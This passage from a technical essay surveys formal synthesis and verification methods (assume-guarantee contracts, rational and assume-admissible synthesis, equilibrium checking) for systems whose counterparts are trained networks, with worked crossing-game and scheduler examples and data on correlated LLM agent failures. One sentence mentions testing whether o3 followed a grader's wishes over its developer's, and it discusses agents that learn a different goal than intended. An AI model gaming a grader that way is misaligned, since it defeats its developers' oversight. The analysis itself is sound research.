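The assumption is that requests keep coming forever, and that after each request no new one comes until there has been a grant (W, or "weak until", also holds if the grant never comes). The system guarantees a grant in the step after every request. A system that never grants meets this specification because it forces the environment to break the assumption. After one request, the environment must either ask again without a grant, which breaks the second part, or stop asking, which breaks the first. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players.

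Some synthesis tools close this loophole with a condition much like Abadi and Lamport's that requires the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A system that refuses the first grant now fails. But weakening the guarantee from "in the next step" to "eventually" reopens the loophole, because a system that never grants anything does not break its guarantee at any particular moment.

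A strategy may be able to make a trained counterpart break its rule. Suppose vehicle 2 goes twice in a row, breaking A, only after one odd sequence of moves. A vehicle 1 built to satisfy A → G could succeed by playing that sequence, because the implication holds whenever A is broken. Aminof and colleagues exclude this vehicle 2 because they cover only counterparts that keep A whatever vehicle 1 does. They also prove that, if any such counterpart exists, some strategy satisfies A → G exactly when some strategy achieves G against all of them. Synthesis tools can therefore search for a strategy that satisfies A → G without missing a solvable problem, but the strategy they find may still behave badly after a breach.

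A breach needn't be anyone's fault. Another example from Bloem and colleagues is a flight control system that works correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a system built only to satisfy the implication may stop serving every plane. It would be much better to serve 100 of them, or all of them a little late. Bloem and colleagues therefore set four goals for a good system:

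| Goal | What the system should do | Example for a vehicle 1 that assumes vehicle 2 never goes twice in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Be Correct | Meet the guarantee whenever the assumption holds | It never crashes while vehicle 2 keeps the rule |
| Don't be Lazy | Meet the guarantee as well as possible even if the assumption fails | After vehicle 2 has broken the rule, it still avoids crashes, if necessary by waiting |
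| Never Give Up | Keep trying if no strategy can force success | It can't force its way across, but it crosses if vehicle 2 lets it |
| Cooperate | Allow or help the environment to keep the assumption | It avoids the sequence of moves that makes vehicle 2 break the rule |

Synthesis from A → G meets only the first of the four goals. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four. For example, assume-guarantee synthesis looks for strategies that still work if the other agent switches to another strategy that keeps the rule. It met "Be Correct" and "Cooperate" but not the other two goals.

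K-resilience is one partial repair. A k-resilient system meets its guarantee despite up to k violations of the assumption in a row or close together, if a long enough period without violations follows. For example, a flight controller with room to hold three extra planes could be 3-resilient if it has time to clear them before the next surge.

How much resilience helps with a trained counterpart depends on how closely its errors follow one another. Suppose the counterpart breaks its rule in one round out of a thousand, at random, and the system needs ten rounds to recover. A system with no resilience then fails about once in 1,000 rounds. A system that tolerates one violation fails only if another follows within ten rounds, which happens about once in 100,000 rounds. But errors of trained policies can cluster, and an opponent that has found a weakness, as KataGo's did, can trigger it again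 immediately. Resilience also requires that a single violation not cause a failure by itself. For the vehicle that goes right after vehicle 2, the first violation is already a crash.

### Rules kept with high probability

If nobody can show that a network always keeps its rule, a contract can instead limit the probability that the network breaks it. If each of ten agents breaks its rule in at most 1% of runs, all ten keep their rules in at least 90% of runs, however their failures depend on one another. In the worst case, no two agents fail in the same run, so the failures add up to 10%. The figure rises to at least 90.4% if the failures are independent, and to at least 99% if all ten agents are copies that fail in exactly the same runs.

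Dependence has the opposite effect on redundant agents. Suppose two agents check the same payments, each misses 1% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If they fail independently, 0.01% of errors get through. If they are copies that miss the same errors, 1% get through, the same as with one checker. The individual error rates don't show which case applies.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the dependence between agents' failures in language models. Its contracts have clauses that a program can check, such as correct order totals, transaction limits and mandatory disclaimers. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. When both agents ran Mistral Small 24B, the first broke its contract on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared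 with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. These joint failures made up 90% of the tasks on which at least one agent failed.

Some of this overlap may come from the handover, since bad work from the first agent gives the second a bad start. But two copies that never saw each other's output still overlapped by 83% to 85%. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association in every comparison, although the overlap in the handover tasks was still 74% or 79%. Whether the replacement came from the same company made no consistent difference.

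Multiplying success rates here makes redundancy look far better than it is and a chain of agents look worse than it is. The product of the two copies' rates puts the share of tasks on which both succeed at 38%, but the actual share was 60%.

Mistral Small is a small model that failed more than a third of the time, so leading models' failures may overlap less. But when xAI's Grok 4.5 was the first agent and Mistral Small the second, both still failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

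Adding up the agents' failure rates always gives a valid lower bound on how often they all succeed, but that bound can be zero. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, for example, might never all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a more useful bound by also measuring how often pairs and triples of agents succeed together, then computing the lowest rate of joint success that fits the data. They applied this method to four agents running the same model. All four succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks, and the guaranteed rate, at 95% confidence, was 25% using pairs and 41% after adding triples.

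### Which situations a failure rate covers

As with KataGo, a failure rate measured with one set of counterparts may not hold with another. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit their certificate to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement they tested.

Contracts make this problem smaller. If any agents break their rules, there must be a first breach, and every agent has kept its rule until then. The probability of any breach is therefore at most the sum, over all agents, of the probability that the agent breaks its rule when no other agent has done so earlier. To estimate these probabilities, testers can ignore cases where a counterpart has already broken its rule.

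These guarantees must still cover everything the other agents might do while keeping the rule, which can be a great deal. For example, the adversaries that beat KataGo followed every rule of Go.

### Planning and training with contracts

The simplest way to make a failure rate carry over is to assume the agents can't affect each other's movements. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) does this for pairs of agents, with two cars at an intersection as a motivating example. Each car assumes the other will obey the traffic laws with a stated high probability, and plans for the worst behaviour this allows. If the two cars break their rules with probability at most δ₁ and δ₂ respectively, both keep them with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

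Kalagarla and colleagues computed such plans for agents on small grids. On an 8-by-8 grid, planning for each agent separately took 57 seconds and earned 98.6% of the best possible reward, while planning jointly took nine and a half hours. But the method requires a separate rule for each agent. "Never both go" concerns both vehicles, so an engineer would first have to split it, for example by letting one vehicle go only in odd-numbered rounds and the other only in even-numbered ones.

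If agents affect each other, training can prepare each one for the worst that rule-keeping neighbours might do. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) trains each agent in a game against an opponent that controls its neighbours and may do anything their rules allow. The agent learns a policy that maximises its worst-case probability of keeping its own rule, using limited information about how far its neighbours have progressed. The paper proves that the product of these worst-case probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that all the agents keep their rules. If each of nine agents achieves 99%, for instance, the probability that all nine keep their rules is at least 91%.

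Multiplying the factors is safe here because each one accounts for the worst behaviour the rule permits from neighbours. The bound covers any neighbour that keeps the rule, even one from a different training process.

One experiment had nine traffic lights, each of which had to keep its queue to at most 20 cars for 100 time steps. The only information a light received about a neighbour was whether its queue was below 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or above 20. Because all the lights had the same task, one round of training was enough for all of them and took 100 minutes on a laptop. In a simpler experiment, two agents learned within ten minutes to swap places on a small grid without colliding.

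The proof applies to the exact worst-case probabilities, but training a neural network only approximates them. For the traffic lights, Kazemi and colleagues estimated success from 1,000 simulated runs of the learned policies. These runs measure how well the policies do on average with one another, which may be much better than they would do with the worst rule-keeping neighbour.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) has the same gap between definition and measurement. It divides a team's task into subtasks, each with a contract that sets a time limit and a required probability of success. Any agent that meets the contract can take the subtask. In the main example, a chess knight, king and rook move through a maze, each in its own way, and press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a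 throne. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at its first plate only 1% of the time. The algorithm switched the team to another route and later gave some of the king's subtasks to the knight.

On three other cooperative tasks, with five training runs each, Klukas and Neary's teams succeeded in 100% of the final tests. In a small timing comparison, competing methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train. By definition, an agent satisfies a contract only if it reaches the required probability from every state in which it might have to take over. Klukas and Neary estimated that probability from sample runs and state that their estimates are not certified lower bounds.

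The proof also assumes that only one step is in progress at a time and that agents not working on it don't interfere. In the maze this is easy to arrange, because idle pieces stand still and two pieces may share a square. At a one-lane crossing, a stopped vehicle can block the other, so the contract would also need a rule about where idle vehicles stop.

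## Synthesis against agents that pursue their own goals

To use a contract, an engineer has to write a rule for the counterpart and check whether the counterpart follows it. If the counterpart has a goal, the engineer can sometimes work out its behaviour from that goal instead. For example, a file-sharing program whose goal is to download will upload if it gets nothing otherwise. In several synthesis methods, the engineer writes a goal for each agent, usually in LTL, and a program constructs a strategy for the system that works as long as the other agents pursue their goals sensibly. Each method defines "sensibly" in its own way, and that definition determines the covered set.

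### Suggesting an equilibrium

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the approach with the example of a network of two peers. Each peer wants to download infinitely often and has no interest in uploading, but one can download only while the other uploads. Neither can achieve its goal against a hostile partner. Suppose peer 0 announces that it will play tit for tat, uploading in the first round and then copying peer 1's previous action. Peer 1 can then keep downloading only if it keeps uploading, so a rational peer 1 will upload and peer 0 will achieve its goal too.

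In general, the engineer supplies a formula φ₀ for the system and formulas φ₁, …, φₙ for the agents around it. The synthesis program looks for a strategy σ₀ for the system and one suggested strategy for each agent, such that:

- the resulting run satisfies φ₀, and
- once σ₀ is fixed, the suggested strategies form an equilibrium among the agents.

The equilibrium may be, for example, a Nash equilibrium or a set of dominant strategies. This form of rational synthesis is called existential because it requires only one good equilibrium.

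Its covered set contains a single strategy per counterpart, the suggested one. The equilibrium gives a rational agent no reason to depart from that strategy, but the proof covers only the run in which no agent departs. Fisman and colleagues defend this for published standards, because a programmer who implements a standard expects other programs to implement it too and, if the standard is an equilibrium, has no reason to deviate. A trained network hasn't implemented a standard, so its training would have to arrive at the suggested strategy and stay there.

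The effect of a small departure depends on the strategies. *Synthesis with rational environments* (Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi, 2016) describes a system that controls the downloads of two agents and whose goal is for both to upload infinitely often. It suggests tit for tat to both. Suppose the agents are networks that each miss one upload in a thousand and never upload by mistake. After the first missed upload, they copy each other's last move, so each uploads only every second round. After the next miss, neither uploads again. Uploads stop after about 1,500 rounds on average: 500 until either agent misses an upload, and another 1,000 because only one agent is then due to upload in each round.

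### Succeeding in every equilibrium

Rational agents may ignore the suggestion. If neither agent in that network ever uploads, they are also in equilibrium, because an agent that started uploading alone still couldn't download. Kupferman and colleagues therefore define a universal form, strong rational synthesis, which synthesizes only σ₀ and requires φ₀ to hold in every equilibrium that the other agents can form once σ₀ is fixed. The file-sharing problem has a solution in the existential form but not in the universal form.

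The covered set is now much larger, but it depends on σ₀ because changing the system's strategy changes what is rational for the other agents. The crossing game shows that this dependence can be sharp. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) extends both forms to randomised strategies and addresses whether the system can secure a payoff of at least μ.

Suppose vehicle 1 is the system and goes with probability 2/13, and let μ be the probability that the two vehicles don't both go. As before, vehicle 2 earns the same whether it goes or waits, so any reply is rational. The existential form gives a μ of 100% because vehicle 2 may always wait, and the universal form gives 84.6% because vehicle 2 may always go.

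If vehicle 1 goes slightly more often, with probability 16%, vehicle 2 earns 0.16 on average by waiting and 0.08 by going. Waiting is then its only rational reply, and the universal guarantee rises to 100%. But this guarantee depends on vehicle 2 acting on a difference of 0.08. A network could still go every time and lose only 0.08 per play on average, which is small compared with the 10 points lost in a crash. The vehicles would then crash in 16% of plays.

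Vehicle 1 can widen the margin by always going. Vehicle 2 then earns 1 by waiting and −10 by going, so even a mediocre network would learn to wait, provided it knows what vehicle 1 will do. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) explicitly assume that the system announces its strategy at the start and cannot change it, and that the others respond. A trained network may have no input for receiving this announcement. If it trained among vehicles that usually wait, it will go, and when it first meets vehicle 1, it has no evidence that vehicle 1 behaves differently.

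A Nash equilibrium also does not protect the agents that keep to it when another agent departs. Kupferman and colleagues consider a stricter kind, the t-immune equilibrium, in which up to t agents may do anything without reducing the payoff of the rest. Suppose each of 20 trained agents independently departs from its strategy in 1% of runs. No agent departs in 82% of runs, and at most one does in 98%, so a 1-immune equilibrium covers many more runs than a Nash equilibrium does. It covers hardly any more if the agents are copies that fail together, because one agent rarely departs alone.

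### Counterparts that protect their own goals

An agent may also harm others when doing so doesn't hinder its own goal. *Games with Secure Equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski, 2004) models this with two players who each try first to reach their own goal. Between outcomes that are equally good for that goal, each prefers those where the other player fails. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under these preferences. If both players reach their goals in it, neither can make the other fail without giving up its own goal, because the other can retaliate.

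Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, use secure equilibria to construct two programs at once. Given goals Φ₁ and Φ₂, they look for strategies σ₁ and σ₂ such that:

- σ₁ ensures Φ₂ → Φ₁ whatever program 2 does,
- σ₂ ensures Φ₁ → Φ₂ whatever program 1 does, and
- σ₁ and σ₂ together satisfy both goals.

In their example, which resembles the crossing, two programs share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each must eventually get it after asking. The method derived Peterson's protocol, a classic solution, from these requirements. In this protocol, a program that needs the resource signals that it does, gives the other program priority, and waits as long as the other also needs the resource and has priority.

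Assume-guarantee synthesis helps when someone changes one of the programs. In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) first synthesized the programs assuming full cooperation. In that solution, program 2 waited for its turn without checking whether program 1 needed the resource. If program 1 stayed busy with other work, program 2 waited forever. The assume-guarantee solution includes the check, so an engineer can replace program 1 with any program that meets program 1's specification.

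The covered set therefore contains every strategy that achieves the counterpart's own goal against σ₁. The strategy need not be optimal in any other respect, so a trained policy is far more likely to belong to this set than to a set of equilibria.

However, the guarantee does not rule out collisions. "Never both use the resource" is part of both goals, so a collision makes both Φ₁ and Φ₂ false, and Φ₂ → Φ₁ remains true. If program 2 is replaced, the method guarantees no collision only by assuming there is none, as in the faulty circular rule for contracts. It protects program 1 only against failures that the replacement could cause while still reaching its own goal, such as program 1 never getting access to the resource.

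*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (Chatterjee and Raman, 2010) defines attacks similarly. Two parties exchange signatures online, and whoever signs first may never get the other's signature. A set of participants attacks the protocol if all of them reach their objectives and somebody else doesn't. Every protocol the method constructs is free of such attacks, and the method rejects a published protocol with known weaknesses. But if a trained negotiator makes a mistake that keeps both sides from reaching their objectives, this definition doesn't count it as an attack.

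### A scheduler that stops forever

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, show with a small example how badly a solution to these problems can behave. A device driver requests two tasks from a scheduler. In each turn the driver moves first and the scheduler second. The scheduler has to:

- serve a request for task 1 in the same turn or the next one,
- serve a request for task 2 in exactly the next turn, and
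- never serve both tasks at once.

The driver's goal is to request each task infinitely often, without repeating a request before the scheduler has served it. Neither side can guarantee its goal on its own. If the driver requests both tasks in every turn, the scheduler cannot reach its goal, and if the scheduler never serves a task, the driver cannot repeat any request without violating its own goal.

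Now consider a pair of strategies that produces these three turns over and over:

| Turn | Driver | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests task 1 | Serves task 1 |
| 2 | Requests task 2 | Waits |
| 3 | Requests nothing | Serves task 2 |

If the driver departs from this sequence, the scheduler permanently stops serving. If the scheduler departs from it, the driver requests both tasks in every turn from then on.

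The pair solves existential rational synthesis, because the run meets both goals and the driver can't do better. The scheduler's strategy also solves the universal form, because the driver can reach its goal only by following the sequence, so every equilibrium follows it. The pair also solves assume-guarantee synthesis. Both sides reach their goals if the run follows the sequence and both fail if it doesn't, so neither succeeds at the other's expense.

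Suppose the driver is a trained network that requests task 2 before task 1. The request is legal and the scheduler could serve it on time, but the scheduler instead stops serving tasks permanently, and every program that depends on the device hangs. If the driver sends 100 requests a second and departs from the sequence once in 100,000 requests, the hang occurs after about 17 minutes on average. The scheduler has still met its specification in the sense of the proof, since a driver that departs from the sequence is irrational, but departing is irrational only because the scheduler then stops serving tasks.

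### Ruling out only dominated strategies

Brenguier and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on such threats. A strategy σ′ dominates σ if it reaches the player's goal against every counterpart strategy that σ succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. In assume-admissible synthesis, each player needs an admissible strategy that reaches its goal against all admissible strategies of the others. The covered set therefore consists of all the others' admissible strategies, and it doesn't change with the system's own strategy.

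The driver's admissible strategies are those that never repeat a pending request and that always make a new request sooner or later after the scheduler has served the old one. The order and timing are otherwise free. The scheduler can deal with all of them as follows:

- If the driver requests both tasks in the same turn, serve task 1 at once and task 2 in the next turn.
- If a request for task 2 is due, serve it.
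- If a request for task 1 has reached its deadline, serve it.

The last two instructions never conflict. They could conflict only if the driver had requested both tasks in the previous turn, but the scheduler would then have served task 1 immediately, unless an earlier request for task 2 was due in that turn. In that case, the driver must have requested task 2 again while the earlier request was still pending. This scheduler can handle the legal but unexpected request that stopped the other one.

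The calculation behind the rule gives each player a value at every point of the game. The value is 1 if the player has a winning strategy from there, −1 if no continuation satisfies its goal, and 0 otherwise. An admissible strategy never makes a move that lowers its player's own value. For the driver, repeating a pending request lowers the value from 0 to −1. The scheduler only needs the driver to avoid this move. If the driver stopped making requests, its strategy would no longer be admissible, but the scheduler would still meet every deadline. In this example, the method in effect derives a contract, "never repeat a pending request", from the driver's goal.

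### Combining strategies that people choose separately

Two companies that solve the same synthesis problem separately may find different solutions. A set of solutions is rectangular if combining agents' parts from different solutions always gives another solution in the set. Each company can then choose its own agent's part without consulting the other. Brenguier and colleagues proved which rules have this property. In rational synthesis, the system fixes its strategy first, and the property concerns combinations of the other agents' strategies.

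| Rule | Covered set | Rectangular? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional winning | All strategies | Yes |
| Existential rational synthesis | The suggested strategies | No |
| Universal rational synthesis, Nash equilibria | Every equilibrium of the others, given the system's strategy | No |
| Universal rational synthesis, dominant strategies | Every combination of the others' dominant strategies, given the system's strategy | Yes |
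| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Every strategy that reaches the counterpart's own goal against the system's strategy | No |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | All admissible strategies | Yes |

The proof for the assume-admissible rule is short. A player's strategy must be admissible and must succeed against all admissible strategies of the others. Neither condition depends on which strategies the others chose, so players can swap in strategies from other solutions one at a time. If some players switch to arbitrary admissible strategies instead, those who kept theirs still succeed.

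The crossing game is a counterexample for the other rules. Each vehicle's goal is to cross infinitely often without a crash. In one assume-guarantee solution, vehicle 1 goes in odd rounds and vehicle 2 in even rounds, and each blocks the crossing forever if the other breaks this schedule. In another, the roles are reversed. If vehicle 1 follows the first solution and vehicle 2 follows the second, they crash in round 1.

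Separate training creates the same mixtures. Suppose two companies each train a pair of vehicles for a single play of the crossing game, and each training run settles with equal probability on "vehicle 1 goes" or "vehicle 2 goes". If vehicle 1 from one company meets vehicle 2 from the other, they crash with probability 1/4 and both wait with probability 1/4. Better training of each pair wouldn't change these probabilities, because every pair already works perfectly in its own company's tests.

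The assume-admissible rule can't fix this, because the repeated crossing has no assume-admissible solution. Always going is admissible for vehicle 2. If vehicle 1 gives way only as long as vehicle 2 has gone in every round so far, always going succeeds and any strategy that waits even once fails. But if vehicle 2 always goes, vehicle 1 can't cross. Agents can choose independently in the scheduler example because the driver's goal excludes everything the scheduler can't handle. At the crossing, the vehicles need a convention that their goals don't provide.

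### How trained policies leave the admissible set

Avoiding dominated strategies can require perfect play. If a player has a winning strategy, then its admissible strategies are exactly its winning ones. Under Go rules that exclude draws, one colour has a winning strategy from the empty board. Whenever KataGo played that colour and lost to the adversary, it must have given away a won position, which no admissible strategy does. Probably no human or program has ever played an admissible strategy for that colour. In the second-price auctions described earlier, bidding one's exact value is the only admissible strategy, so bidding even three cents too low is inadmissible.

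*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) extends admissibility to simultaneous moves and randomised strategies. It defines success in two ways. "Sure" success requires every possible run to satisfy the goal, while "almost sure" success requires the goal to be satisfied with probability one. The choice of definition can reverse which strategy is better. Suppose a player has to match an opponent's choice between two moves, and may keep trying. Choosing at random each time succeeds with probability one, so it is better than sticking to one move under the almost-sure definition. It is worse under the sure definition, because random choices might never match, whatever the opponent does.

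A network that picks from a list of actions usually computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action a the probability

e^{z_a} / Σ_b e^{z_b},

where the z values are the network's outputs. This is never exactly zero. If the driver is such a network and samples its actions, it has some small probability ε of repeating a pending request in any turn where one is pending. Over an endless run with a scheduler that serves its requests, it will do so with probability one. It therefore fails to reach its own goal against every scheduler, and the same driver without the slip dominates it. However small ε is, the driver lies outside the covered set.

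The damage may still be small. The scheduler's requirements are safety properties, and its strategy meets them until the driver first makes the forbidden request. The probability of a missed deadline over n turns is therefore at most nε, or 0.1% over a million turns if ε is one in a billion. An engineer can also remove the problem by blocking that request before it reaches the scheduler. No such bound on failure is available for liveness goals, which concern the infinite run.

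A single early request at the wrong moment can free the scheduler from all its obligations. Suppose the driver requests task 2 in turn 1, and in turn 2 requests task 1 and, too early, task 2 again. The scheduler must serve task 2 in turn 2 for the first request and in turn 3 for the second. Task 1 also needs turn 2 or turn 3, so no legal schedule exists, and the rule then allows the scheduler to do anything, including stopping forever. Without the request for task 1, the early request would have been harmless, because the scheduler could have served task 2 twice in a row.

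The driver could also repeat requests without making a mistake, because it has learned a different goal. If training rewarded it for each task 2 that the scheduler completed, and never penalised repeated requests, repeating them could be its best strategy. That strategy would be admissible for the goal the driver learned, even though it is dominated for the goal the engineer wrote down.

### Counterparts with several goals

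A fleet of vehicles with one owner can agree on a joint plan, whereas Nash equilibrium treats the other agents as selfish individuals who can't. Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2021), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (full version)*, model such a group as a single player with several goals. This player responds to the system's announced strategy with a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other available outcome achieves all the same goals and at least one more. The system has to succeed in every Pareto-optimal outcome.

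In their example, the group has three goals. Under one system strategy, the group can achieve goal 1 alone, or goals 2 and 3 together. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but the system fails when the group achieves goal 1 alone. The system then changes its strategy so that the group can also achieve goals 1 and 2 together. Goal 1 alone is no longer Pareto-optimal, and the system succeeds in both Pareto-optimal outcomes.

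The guarantee covers only groups that notice the better option and take it. A trained fleet that learned a reliable way to achieve goal 1 may go on using it, in which case the system still fails. This could easily happen if the new option was rare in training. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin extend the idea to costs, such as the time each agent needs to reach its target. The group then has to meet a more exact requirement, because it must find a route that it can't shorten for one member without lengthening another's.

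### Whether goals are easier to know than behaviour

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin defend this approach by arguing that detailed models of people or sophisticated robots are hard to build, while their overall goals are often easier to identify. This is plausible for people. Nearly all drivers want to get home without a crash, even though nobody can write down how a driver will behave at every crossing.

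How much the argument helps depends on how exactly the engineer has to know the goal. Suppose vehicle 2 has learned to value a crash at −c instead of −10, and vehicle 1 goes with probability p. Vehicle 2 earns p by waiting and 2(1 − p) − cp by going, so it prefers to wait if

p > 2/(3 + c).

If vehicle 1 always goes, vehicle 2 waits for any c above −1, so the engineer needs to know only that vehicle 2 would rather yield than crash. But if vehicle 1 goes with probability 16%, vehicle 2 waits only if c is above 9.5. A 6% error in the engineer's estimate of c can then lead to a crash in 16% of plays, despite a guarantee of no crashes. The defence works for conclusions that hold under every plausible version of the goal, but synthesis programs don't search for those unless the engineer specifies that they should.

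An engineer who isn't sure of the other agent's goal can list several candidates and require the system to succeed against rational agents with each of those goals. But the set of behaviors the system must handle then grows quickly. If the list includes the vehicle that always goes because its simulator failed to register low-speed collisions, vehicle 1 can stay safe only by waiting.

Trained agents weaken the argument in another way. Their developers write the reward, so they know it exactly, but it determines which goal the network learned only where training included situations that distinguished between the possible goals. For example, to find out whether o3 followed the grader's wishes or those of OpenAI's leadership, researchers had to test it where the two conflicted. With people, an engineer can draw on other evidence about goals, such as who pays for the damage. With a network, most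 of the evidence about its goal is its behaviour, so the goal can hardly be easier to know than the behaviour.

An agent can have a known goal and still pursue it badly. KataGo's training rewarded winning, but no one predicted from that goal that the program would let an amateur capture its largest group.

The owner's goals are a firmer basis for synthesis. A robotaxi company loses money when its cars crash, so it will retrain the network that drives them if they crash often. The company's incentives therefore shape the network's behaviour, but only through retraining after crashes.

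## Verifying properties of equilibrium behaviour

Synthesis constructs a strategy for an agent that doesn't exist yet. If all the agents already exist, an engineer can leave them as they are and use rational verification to check a property φ in their Nash equilibria. Researchers distinguish three problems, in which a profile is a set of strategies, one per agent:

| Problem | Question | Complexity if the goals are in LTL |
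|---|---|---|
| E-Nash | Does φ hold in at least one Nash equilibrium? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| A-Nash | Does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is-NE | Is this particular profile a Nash equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete |

Ordinary LTL model checking is in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The time needed for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about four billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

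A-Nash is so hard because it includes the synthesis problem as a special case. Suppose two players take turns, one with the goal φ and the other with the goal ¬φ. Then φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when the first player has a winning strategy, so solving A-Nash also decides whether such a strategy exists. Both problems are easier when the goals are simpler. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) considers goals of the form "if these events keep recurring, those events keep recurring". With such goals, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete when φ can be any LTL property. If φ has the same form as the goals, E-Nash takes only polynomial time for a fixed number of agents.

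An engineer who wants a guarantee needs a positive answer to A-Nash. A positive answer to E-Nash shows only that there is a good outcome that the agents would have no reason to leave once they reached it.

### What the tools compute

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which takes a program and an LTL goal for each agent, along with a property φ. EVE converts the problem into a collection of parity games, which are well-studied two-player games on graphs. It reports whether the system has an equilibrium and whether φ holds in some or all equilibria, and it can output the strategies. It considers only deterministic strategies.

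Goals in EVE are all-or-nothing, so perpetual collision can be an equilibrium at the crossing. Suppose each vehicle's goal is to cross infinitely often without ever crashing. If both go in every round, both fail, but neither can succeed by changing its strategy alone, because a vehicle that waits still never gets across. The property "never both go" therefore fails A-Nash, but it passes E-Nash because taking turns is also an equilibrium. With the payoffs from the table, perpetual collision would not be an equilibrium, because either vehicle would do better by waiting.

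PRISM-games, a second tool, handles probabilities and numerical payoffs. It can compute the highest probability with which a group of agents can force an outcome, whatever the others do. It can also compute an equilibrium, looking for the subgame-perfect one with the highest total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies are still in equilibrium from every point of the game, including points that normal play never reaches.

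In a single play of the crossing game, the vehicles earn the highest total payoff, 3, when one goes and the other waits. The symmetric equilibrium, in which each goes with probability 2/13, has an expected total of 4/13, so PRISM-games would not return it. The tool's result describes the best equilibrium, but the vehicles may play a different one.

### From "in every equilibrium" to "in practice"

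Suppose φ passes A-Nash. To conclude that φ will hold when the agents run, an engineer also has to assume that:

1. the goals in the model are the ones the agents pursue,
2. the agents play some equilibrium,
3. they all play the same equilibrium, and
4. they would carry out the punishments that this equilibrium prescribes if somebody departed from it.

When agents play an equilibrium, their strategies include its punishments, but these need separate attention because they don't appear in normal play.

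If the engineer assumes the wrong goal for a vehicle, a crash can occur even if φ holds in every equilibrium under both the assumed goal and the real one. For example, if vehicle 2 learned in the simulator that failed to register low-speed collisions, going is always best for it, so the game it learned has one equilibrium, in which it goes and vehicle 1 waits. "Never both go" holds in that equilibrium and in both deterministic equilibria of the engineer's game. But vehicle 1 may follow the equilibrium of the engineer's game in which it goes, while vehicle 2 follows the equilibrium of the learned game and also goes, causing a crash.

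Training may not lead to an equilibrium, as KataGo's losses to its adversaries showed. Some games also have no equilibrium of the kind the tool considers. Suppose vehicle 1 is a police car that tries to match vehicle 2's choice, while vehicle 2 tries to avoid a match. Whatever they choose in a single play, one of them would have done better by choosing differently, so no deterministic equilibrium exists. Every property then holds vacuously in all equilibria, including both "they crash" and "they don't crash".

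*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* identifies this weakness in turn-based games with average payoffs, which may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. It proposes requiring φ to hold against every response that is as rational as the game allows, and defines such responses using ε-equilibria. A simpler precaution is to check first that an equilibrium exists, which EVE can do.

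Even fully rational agents may not play the same equilibrium. As described earlier, vehicles from different companies can each learn their part of a different equilibrium. A rule such as "play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff" would not help them, because two equilibria tie for the highest total, 3.

### Punishments off the expected path

These tools rely on punishments to find equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues proved that a run can come from an equilibrium exactly when the other agents could punish every agent that fails its goal on that run. Punishing an agent means jointly preventing it from ever reaching its goal after it departs from the run, whatever the step at which it departs. An equilibrium therefore consists of an expected run and a set of threats to punish departures from it.

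Threats can sustain equilibria in which the vehicles crash on purpose. Suppose the two vehicles play the crossing game forever with deterministic strategies, and each cares about its average payoff per round. They take turns, except that in every 100th round both deliberately go and crash. Each earns −10 in a crash and averages 1.5 in the other rounds, so it averages 1.385 overall. If one vehicle skips a crash by waiting, the other goes in every round from then on, and the vehicle that waited can't average more than 1. Neither gains by skipping the crash, so this schedule is an equilibrium. The same threat can sustain a crash as often as every 23 rounds.

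"Never both go" therefore fails A-Nash in the repeated game even without randomness. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't help, because the punishment is itself an equilibrium in which one vehicle always goes and the other always waits. Equilibria in which robotaxis crash on schedule are implausible, but an engineer who wants to exclude them needs a reason other than rationality.

Useful equilibria can also depend on threats that a trained network may not carry out. In the file-sharing example, peer 1 uploads only because peer 0 would otherwise stop uploading. If peer 0 trained only with partners that always uploaded, it had no reason to learn to stop when a partner didn't. Every run would still look like the equilibrium as long as peer 1 kept uploading. But if peer 1 continues to learn, it may skip an upload, find that its downloads continue, and stop uploading.

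Subgame perfection excludes threats that a rational agent would not want to carry out. Peer 0's problem is different, because it would benefit from stopping its uploads but never learned to stop.

### Why being close to equilibrium is not enough

Suppose vehicle 2 always goes. Vehicle 1 should always wait, but wrongly goes 1% of the time. Vehicle 1 then earns

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

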